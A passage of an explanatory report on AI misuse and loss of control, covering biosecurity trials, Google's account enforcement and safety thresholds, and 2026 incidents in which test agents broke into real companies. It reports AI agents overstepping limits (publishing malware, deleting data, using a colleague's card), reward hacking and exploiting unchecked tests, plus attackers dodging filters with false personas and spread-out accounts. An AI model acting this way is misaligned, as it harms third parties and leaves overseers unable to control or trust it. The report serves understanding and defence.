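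Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict this result. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, most had expected a different result, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk.

The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. That fits the invented numbers above, where better planning hardly helped people who could not do the practical work.

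### Misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Trials show what people can do under test conditions, while company reports describe what users have tried. Google publishes such reports, but some of the most detailed cases come from its competitors. A company can report only what it detects on its own service, so these reports mostly leave out misuse of open-weight models.

AI has been most clearly useful to criminals in cyberattacks. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, Claude contributed to nearly every step of an extortion scheme. It helped to break into networks, chose which data to steal and drafted the demands. Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards* reports 17 target organisations in one month, including healthcare and government bodies, and demands above $500,000. The demands do not show how much, if anything, the victims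 paid.

Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differed from the rest in orchestration, meaning how well they coordinated AI and other tools over the course of an attack, and no longer in technical skill. The analysis covered only attackers whom Anthropic had caught, and the most skilful may be better at avoiding detection.

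Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons work. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, that Anthropic said lone individuals could now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier.

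One of the biological cases shows how hard it can be to identify a bad actor. A user asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. A grant application is an open request for scientific funding, and the reported details don't establish that the applicant wanted a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) quotes Anthropic's careful statement that the scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". If the applicant meant well, the case was not misuse, though the research might still have been dangerous.

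All but one of the September cases involved Anthropic's less powerful models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The exception involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Stronger safeguards on the Fable and Mythos models may explain this pattern, but those models were also newer, so misuse of them had less time to come to light.

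AI seems to have mattered less in influence campaigns than the headlines suggest. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two groups of accounts the company had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them use it to create campaign material. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) explains that much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

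The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. OpenAI rated the campaign Category 5, higher than any operation it had disrupted before. The rating covers the whole campaign, including the work of people who never used ChatGPT, so it does not measure how much ChatGPT helped. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the operators told their bosses about false stories that news outlets had picked up, though they had a reason to exaggerate their success.

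AI makes text easy to produce, but the Iranian and Russian campaigns still had to find readers. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared to attract little attention. Editors who accepted the articles gave the campaign far more reach than the comments did. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described an elaborate fake think tank based in Israel that also seemed to reach relatively small audiences.

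### How far the null results reassure

The laboratory trial, the cyberattack trial and Amazon's biological results all support the view that uplift is small or that other obstacles matter more. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also stresses that tests of AI models are far from estimating real-world risk. If an attacker cannot do the laboratory work, a model that answers virology questions better than a virologist may not make an attack any more likely.

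A more recent null result comes from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It compares the company's model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, on a biological planning task for novices and concludes that neither gave them material help. But the trial had only 20 participants, one with an extreme score, and a trial that small can easily miss a large effect.

The main reply to the sceptics is that the best trials tested old models. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to METR, and the results appeared about six months after it ended. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year. It estimates that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It also warns that trials may underestimate AI if participants are slow to learn how to use it. For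 example, 40% of participants never showed the models a photograph of their work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for a step that required a correct choice at a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could work, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

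The models' bad advice had led to failures that looked like clumsiness in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors in their advice. They acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway, and a novice still has to take in the better advice. Their analysis is a good reason to expect a new trial to show more uplift, but it cannot replace that trial.

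In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) question whether tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, is a real obstacle. They argue that sceptics lump together basic techniques, which beginners can learn in weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. They believe the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic techniques. Yet most novices in the laboratory trial failed after eight weeks of practice, which suggests that learning the techniques one by one is easier than combining them without a teacher.

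Tests suggest that newer models give more help. Anthropic ran two biological uplift trials on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In one trial, people who used the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for users of Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the results. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Users of Opus 4.6 made more errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, so either progress is uneven or differences of this size are partly chance.

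By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest models could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known kind of weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The evidence for the second half of that judgement is thin. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed it, points out that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The largest trials of 2025 and 2026 also mostly left out people with a basic university training in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that these people may gain more than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

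Automation could eventually remove part of the practical obstacle. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. Turner notes that the study did not show that novices could use it for dangerous work. If such laboratories start taking orders from the public, customers will be able to buy the practical skill that most trial participants lacked, and preventing misuse will depend heavily on whether the laboratories check what they are asked to make.

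## How Google limits misuse, including by disabling accounts

When people use Gemini through Google's apps or developer services, the model runs on Google's computers, so Google can check each request, block an answer, review an account's activity and close the account. It cannot do any of this for a model running on other people's computers, and attackers have found ways around these controls even on Google's own service.

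### One request and the defences it meets

A hacker who wants to break into an American company's web server might tell Gemini that they are a security researcher trying out a new tool, paste in test results from the server and ask which weaknesses to look at next. A China-based group known as APT31 did something very similar in late 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group.

Google's usage policy prohibits this. The policy sets out what Gemini should refuse and gives Google grounds for closing an account, but it can't stop anyone by itself, so engineers train the model to follow it. They use two methods that Google names in its February 2026 progress report. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model example requests with good answers, including refusals, and adjust its parameters so that it produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers,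 a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common.

The model can base a refusal only on the conversation. An honest tester might paste in the same results and ask the same question, so hackers pretend to have legitimate jobs. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while the group looked for flaws in TP-Link device software.

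Separate safety filters also check requests and answers. A typical filter is a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, and the service can block anything that scores too high. If a false story gets Gemini to comply with a forbidden request, a filter may still block the request or the answer, because it is a different program with different training.

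Filters have trouble with harmful projects made up of harmless-looking requests. HONESTCUE, a malicious program that Google's analysts first saw in September 2025, sends Gemini a fixed request for a short piece of code that downloads a file and runs it. HONESTCUE runs the code directly in the computer's memory, which leaves no file on the disk for security software to find. Plenty of ordinary software also downloads and runs files, for example to install updates. The analysts thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the request malicious without knowing about the malware.

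An account's history can reveal more than a single request. Google's automated systems and human reviewers study usage logs and reports from users, and its analysts compare activity on Gemini with attacks elsewhere. A group they call UNC6418 used Gemini to look for login details and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, the analysts saw the group target all of those accounts with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. The campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

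Google needs to review accounts even when Gemini refuses harmful requests. UNC795, a group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to correct its code and do research. Gemini refused to create tools that broke Google's policy, but the group kept coming back for help with ordinary programming, which refusals alone would not have stopped.

In such cases, Google disables the account or the project, which is the unit through which developers access Gemini for their own software. Google DeepMind then uses what it learns to improve the classifiers and the model, so that similar requests are more likely to fail.

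Google also tries to find weaknesses before attackers do. Its Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members imitate malicious users, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Automated systems try many more attacks. Google also gave outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, access to Gemini 3 before releasing it.

### The groups Google found

Analysts usually identify hackers by their methods and equipment, so they give each group a label. "APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", and analysts use "UNC" for groups they have not yet fully categorised. The table lists groups from Google's February 2026 report, which covers the last quarter of 2025.

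| Group | Link, according to Google | Use of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| APT31 | China | Analysing weaknesses and planning tests against US targets |
| APT41 (likely) | China | Developing malicious tools and translating code |
| UNC795 | China | Correcting code and building an AI tool to search code for flaws |
| Temp.HEX | China | Collecting details about people in Pakistan and separatist organisations |
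| APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, inventing false identities and developing malware |
| UNC2970 | North Korea | Studying defence companies' jobs and salaries in order to pose as recruiters |
| UNC6418 | Unknown | Looking for login details and email addresses |

Google reports that it disabled the "assets" linked to each of these groups. It does not say how many accounts or projects that included, and neither the February nor the May report gives a total. The reports are good evidence that Google acts against particular groups, but they cannot show what share of misuse it catches.

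Google also disabled every account and project it could link to Xanthorox, a service for criminals. Its sellers advertised it as their own private AI system, but the analysts found it ran on several companies' commercial models, including Gemini. Google took similar action against propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia who used Gemini for research and to prepare articles. The analysts had not found the resulting text in circulation.

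These cases are separate from Google's enforcement against advertisers. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 for breaking its advertising rules, which an advertiser can do without using Gemini, so the figure is not a count of people who misused its AI.

The largest number in the February report is the more than 100,000 prompts Google detected in an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability by distillation. This has little to do with hacking, and Google treats it mainly as theft of intellectual property. Google can respond in real time by making the answers less useful for training a copy, without first finding and closing every account. Distillation can still contribute to misuse, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

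In February, the analysts had not seen state-backed hackers or propagandists gain any ability that fundamentally changed the threat. Three months later, they reported the first case in which they believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google told the maker about the flaw and may have prevented a mass attack.

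By September, attackers were giving agents longer tasks. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. CyberInsider, covering the same research, reported that the techniques were old, but that the analysts were impressed by how quickly the agents combined them and how little help they needed.

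Google's next report, in November, described a system called "exploit_agent", according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Such tools are fast but leave many traces that investigators can use. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system attacked flaws that already had a fix. It could therefore succeed only where the fix had not been installed. In September, the analysts had not yet seen an agent both find unknown flaws and exploit them in real attacks without human help, and an attack on known flaws does not change that.

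These attacks show what criminals can do with AI in general, and some had no apparent connection with Gemini. For example, Google's analysts did not believe that Gemini had helped create the zero-day exploit.

### What closing an account achieves

Closing an account interrupts an attacker's work, especially when the malware itself depends on Gemini. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. If Google disables the program's access key, every copy using that key immediately stops getting these instructions, including copies on phones that Google cannot reach. But PROMPTSPY's makers prepared for this and can send a new key to infected phones.

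Attackers also spend money and time replacing accounts. If accounts last three days instead of 30, an attacker needs about 120 a year instead of 12. Underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Account closures may have contributed, but Google's analysts also saw growing demand, which could raise prices on its own.

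An attacker's account history can also reveal their next target or the flaw they are trying to exploit, and Google can use this information to protect people who have never used Gemini. Closing the account early protects potential victims sooner, but it also alerts the attacker that someone has noticed.

### How attackers get back in

Some attackers open new accounts. The May report describes a Chinese-linked group, UNC6201, that tried to use a publicly available script to register premium AI accounts and cancel them immediately. The script was meant to automate the whole process, including the puzzles and text-message codes that websites use to block automated registrations. If the script works reliably, a banned user can replace an account in minutes.

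Other attackers spread their work over many accounts. UNC5673, which Google also links to China, used software that combines accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single connection. A thousand suspicious requests from one account are easy to notice, but they are harder to spot when spread over 200 accounts, with five requests each. Google's analysts therefore recommend looking for signs that the traffic comes through the same intermediary, instead of judging each account alone.

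UNC5673 overlaps with Temp.HEX, one of the groups whose assets Google had disabled by February. The overlap suggests that closing accounts had not driven this wider circle of hackers away from Gemini, though it does not prove that the same people came back. APT42 appears again in SecurityWeek's account of the September report, which calls it Calanque Ion and includes Gemini among its tools. That description closely resembles the activity from February, so it may refer partly to the same events.

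Stolen access causes a different problem because the account belongs to an innocent person or company. CyberInsider reports that Google found a criminal system for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets, some for AI services. In another case, an attacker used a leaked key to set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account. Closing such an account stops the attacker but can also cut off the victim's legitimate work. Google may do better to cancel the stolen key and help the owner recover the account.

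Attackers can also switch to another company's AI. In a campaign that began in December 2025, criminals got several chatbots, including Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to write realistic computer advice containing a command that installed malware. They then directed victims to the shared conversations. Google could block the conversations shared through Gemini, but the criminals had four other services to use. According to Fortune (2026), Google disclosed only that the attackers in the zero-day case had most likely used neither Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so closing Gemini accounts would probably not have stopped them.

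Developers have less control over the misuse of open-weight models, because there is no account to disable. A person who downloads one can run it in private, remove any separate filters and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer also has no logs to check for misuse. Google releases its own open-weight models, called Gemma, and lists such releases in its progress report as a way of making AI widely accessible. It has to prevent misuse of these models mostly before release, by testing them and leaving out dangerous abilities where it can.

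Account controls have remained useful partly because criminals want to use the best commercial models. In February, Google's analysts wrote that attackers had trouble developing their own models and relied on mature ones such as Gemini. If an open-weight model can do a harmful task equally well, Google's refusal to help does little to hinder the attacker. If open-weight models are a year behind, Google's controls can keep that help from some attackers for about a year, which gives defenders time to prepare.

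### Why rare abuse produces many false alarms

Google could catch more attackers by closing accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also close many honest people's accounts. When abuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, or 1,000 in total. A detector correctly flags 95% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The calculation works the same way with real numbers.

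| | Users | Flagged by the detector | Still flagged after human review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 950 | 855 |
| Honest | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Share malicious | 0.01% | 0.94% | about 46% |

The detector flags about 105 honest users for every malicious one. The last column shows the accounts that remain if reviewers then recognise 90% of the malicious users and clear 99% of the honest ones. Reviewers would have to examine over 100,000 cases, and more than half of the remaining accounts would still belong to honest people.

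In general, if *p* is the share of users who are malicious, *t* the share of malicious users whom the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest users whom it flags, then the share of flagged users who are malicious is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters a great deal. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest users instead of 1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms before any human review. Raising *t* from 95% to 100% would add only 50 correct flags.

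A company can therefore require different amounts of evidence for different responses. Blocking one answer by mistake is annoying, but the user can usually rephrase the question. Closing an account by mistake can make someone lose their work, so it should require stronger evidence, such as the link to a known attack that Google had for UNC6418.

### The OpenClaw suspensions

In February 2026, Google restricted or suspended paying customers who had used Gemini through OpenClaw, a third-party AI agent. The customers subscribed to Google's AI Ultra plan or used Antigravity, Google's platform for writing software with agents. They had connected OpenClaw through OAuth, a system that lets one program use an account at another service without the password.

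According to the OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, an AI-generated entry in its database of AI incidents, Google gave "malicious usage" and a decline in service quality as its reasons for the restrictions and suspensions. Some customers also had trouble with their wider Google accounts. The entry does not give the number of people affected.

Misuse, unlike heavy or unauthorised use, involves an intention to harm. A company may reasonably limit traffic that slows its service for other customers, but generating that traffic does not show such an intention, and neither does breaking the company's terms by connecting an unapproved program. The OECD entry describes the activity as misuse and counts the slower service as harm, but it identifies no customer who was trying to cause that harm.

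OpenClaw traffic may have been hard to judge from the outside, because both an agent and an attacker's automated system can send requests all day at a pace no human could match. Google's analysts later found attackers experimenting with OpenClaw for research into software flaws, so use of the tool was not enough to distinguish honest customers from hackers. A temporary limit on the number of requests would have protected the service with less disruption to customers, whatever their intentions. Suspending a person's wider Google account is much harsher, since the account may also hold their email, photographs and documents.

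### Thresholds for the most dangerous abilities

Google has a separate process, the Frontier Safety Framework, for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. It sets capability thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Three of the framework's areas concern misuse, and it also covers misalignment.

The September 2025 version defines them broadly. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale. The level for cyberattacks applies the same idea to high-impact attacks. The third level, for harmful manipulation, was new in that version and covers models that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations.

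Google tests its models against these levels during development. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to leave enough time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case before general release, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

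The framework also requires protection against theft of the model's parameters. A thief with a copy of Gemini could run it like an open-weight model, without Google's filters or account reviews.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, described the commitment in July 2026 in an interview, mainly about biology, in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*. If a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, she said, "then we would not be launching". She added that Google's evaluations showed it had not yet reached that threshold.

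This is a stronger commitment than a promise to close accounts, because it applies before anyone can misuse the model. But Google writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Phrases such as "severe scale" also leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's assessment of its own latest models in September 2026 was less reassuring. The difference may lie in the models, but the two companies also use different tests and thresholds, so the public cannot easily tell.

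### Defences outside the model

In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Their main example is phishing. A model that writes a polite email asking the reader to open a link has no information about where the link will lead or who will receive the message. An honest company might send the same text, so the model has little basis for refusing. Email providers and web browsers can examine the link itself and block it, whether a person or a machine wrote the email.

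Google's cases support much of this argument. HONESTCUE's request looked harmless, and APT31's questions resembled those of an honest security tester. Defences outside the model also work against attackers who use a rival service or an open-weight model, whom changes to Gemini cannot stop.

However, the argument is weaker against the service around a model than against the model alone. Google can see an account's earlier requests and compare them with attacks elsewhere, so it has some of the context that Gemini lacks in a single conversation. Safeguards on the model can also matter where it gives substantial help, as they did in Amazon's radiological tests. Defences outside the model can be too slow. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so preventing even some biological attacks at the model is very useful.

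Some of Google's work against misuse already happens outside the model. When criminals used shared chatbot conversations to spread malware, its advertising and Safe Browsing teams worked to block the pages and keep people from promoting them. Google Play Protect, a security service built into most Android phones, blocks known versions of PROMPTSPY whether or not the malware's key still works. Google has also built two agents, Big Sleep to find unknown software flaws and CodeMender to repair them. Big Sleep helped find one flaw that attackers were about to use, and Google's analysts stopped them.

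Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to biology in July 2026, when it announced a bioresilience programme with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The programme aims to improve detection of dangerous organisms, speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, and strengthen responses to outbreaks. Google said it had formed more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, researchers and biosecurity organisations.

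The programme also gives trusted partners wider access to Google's models and agents. The Frontier Safety Framework treats such restricted releases as low-risk, which is reasonable as long as Google checks the partners carefully and they protect their accounts from theft. The announcement set out aims and partnerships, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results. If it leads to faster detection and better vaccines, these will also help against natural outbreaks and attackers who never used a Google model.

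## Loss of control: how an agent comes to do what its designers did not intend

Hassabis's second risk begins with agents that cause harm while working for honest users. Closing an account stops a hostile user but does not address this problem. By the time he spoke in Dublin in October 2026, there had been several real cases.

### From an approximate goal to an unwanted action

People who give an agent a task can't list everything it should avoid, so their instructions only approximate what they want. In an evaluation that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, Claude had to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out some actions but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Claude submitted a false tip on a page where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, according to 刘 (2026) in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, an article for the Chinese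 business news outlet Yicai. A human tester would have known not to do this without being told. The site's spam filter blocked the tip.

Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between what people ask for and what they want, because it rewards high scores. A coding agent's score might be the share of automated tests its program passes. The developers want a program that works, but a program can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests.

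Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent learns to pass tests by a shortcut instead of an honest repair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest repair passes the tests 60% of the time and a shortcut passes 95% of the time, and that the agent at first takes the shortcut in 10% of its attempts. If each round of training makes each method more common in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of a shortcut grow by a factor of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, per round. The agent then takes the shortcut in just over half of its attempts after five rounds and in 92% after ten.

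Real training is less simple, partly because developers look for such weaknesses and remove them. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to search the training of five Claude models for episodes in which the model recognised a rule, justified breaking it and then did so. The classifier flagged between about 2% and 4% of episodes. In the largest group of flagged episodes from Claude Mythos 5, the model reasoned that the tests would not check what it was doing. But the rates stayed level or fell during training, unlike the runaway growth in the invented example.

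An agent can also learn an aim that matches its designers' wishes in training but not elsewhere. A company might train an agent to send each invoice to the manager responsible for it. In every training example, that manager happens to be first on the staff list. An agent that has learned to pick the first name gets the same perfect score as one that has learned to find the responsible person. The difference shows only when the agents work at a company that lists its staff alphabetically. More training on the same examples would not help, because neither agent makes any errors on them.

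Something similar may have happened to Claude Mythos 5. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on imitation websites, where a reckless action harms nobody. In about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, it justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. It was right that the website was an imitation, but the same habit is dangerous if a model mistakes the real internet for a simulation.

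Anthropic also tested whether cheating in training can carry over into more serious misbehaviour. Its researchers deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. They then gave this variant and eight ordinary Claude models a hacking exercise that they could not complete honestly. The models could get the answer only by attacking a simulated copy of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although the instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. The variant attacked in 38% of runs (plausible range about 26% to 52%), and the ordinary models never did. The researchers had made the attack easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The result is good evidence that rewarded cheating can spread to new situations, but not that ordinary training produces models like the variant.

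Finally, some sub-goals help with almost any task. An agent booking a flight or looking for a new drug can usually do more with extra passwords, money or computers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has long argued that staying switched on is another such sub-goal, because a machine cannot finish its task once somebody turns it off. Even without a fear of death, a machine whose plan treats being switched off as a failure will plan to prevent it, and a small error in its goal can become a conflict over who controls it.

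### Why longer tasks raise the stakes

A person using a chatbot can read each answer before acting on it, but an agent may take a thousand actions before anyone checks them, so even a very low error rate matters. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is *p*ⁿ. The following toy calculation uses invented success rates.

| Steps in the task | Each step right 99% of the time | Each step right 99.9% of the time | Each step right 99.99% of the time |
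|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a 1,000-step task without error in about 37% of runs. Tasks of this length are realistic. Three of the runs in which Claude models broke into real systems in 2026 lasted about 1,300 to 2,100 actions.

Real errors, however, are not independent. Agents often notice a mistake and correct it, as the agent in the online shop did when its first repair failed, so a run with an error may still end well. But one false belief can cause a series of errors, each of which would make sense if the belief were true.

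Suppose 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps contain 1,000 errors in total, which is again one error per 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, about 630 runs have at least one, and most of those have only one or two. But the errors could all come from 20 runs that began with a false belief and went wrong 50 times each, while the other 980 runs had no errors. A tester who checked ten runs at random would then have an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though the bad runs were far worse than any in the independent case.

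Anthropic measured one way an agent's earlier actions influence its later ones. It replayed parts of a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had gone far beyond its task, and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task did not name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came directly before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. An instruction given at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect by the time it matters most.

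### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. Most of these cases involved a "capture the flag" exercise, in which testers hide a piece of information, the flag, on a practice computer and ask the model to break in and find it. Developers normally run such exercises without the filters that block hacking requests, to see what the model can do. The security company Irregular provided the tests in the Google, Anthropic and Meta cases.

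Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a security exercise in May 2026. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, explains that Gemini was asked to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but the company had the same name as a real one. Irregular had not meant Gemini to have internet access. In one case, the model guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two, it found and used login details that someone had left in public. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped once it realised that the companies were real, but does not report whether its instructions had told it that it was offline.

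Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July. The Wall Street Journal made the Gemini break-ins public in September, and Google confirmed them on the 18th. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with its partner on changes to the tests. The comments Sabin quotes are about the testing process and contain no judgement of Gemini's behaviour. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the details pointed to human error. Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered.

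Anthropic has published much more about its four incidents. In each, the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early on | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
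| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one; in the worst run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account | In the worst run, the company's server stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
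| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut itself off from its target | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It reached its limit on the amount of text it could process |

The Mythos 5 run shows how sub-goals multiply. The model tried to reach the flag by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an account to publish there and an email address to open the account. It then looked for a phone number to register an address, and for money to pay for the number. Nobody had asked it to do any of this. It eventually got an account another way, and PyPI removed the package within an hour.

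These models, though, seem to have been pursuing their task too persistently rather than trying to stay switched on. Opus 4.6 tried to end its task when it lost its target, but the command failed. It tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. When researchers replayed the internal model's run and gave it a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within a few turns of losing its target. Some of the persistence came from tests that gave the models no way to quit.

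After OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them on 30 July. By then, the company had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

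Meta disclosed its case in early August. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article, says that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. It also cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal systems. Irregular said this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) says Meta was still investigating and had promised a report. Neither article describes the model's instructions or how the break-in was discovered, so there is much less basis for judging Meta's model than Anthropic's.

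### Configuration error or misaligned model?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment.) The models had been told they were offline and asked to hack something, so they arguably had reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The company also said, in a statement TechSpot quotes, that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

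Some outside commentators also emphasize the set-up. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called OpenAI's break-in more a story about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases, arguing that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* says the hacks would not have happened without prompting, and quotes a commentator who doubts that models were escaping on their own.

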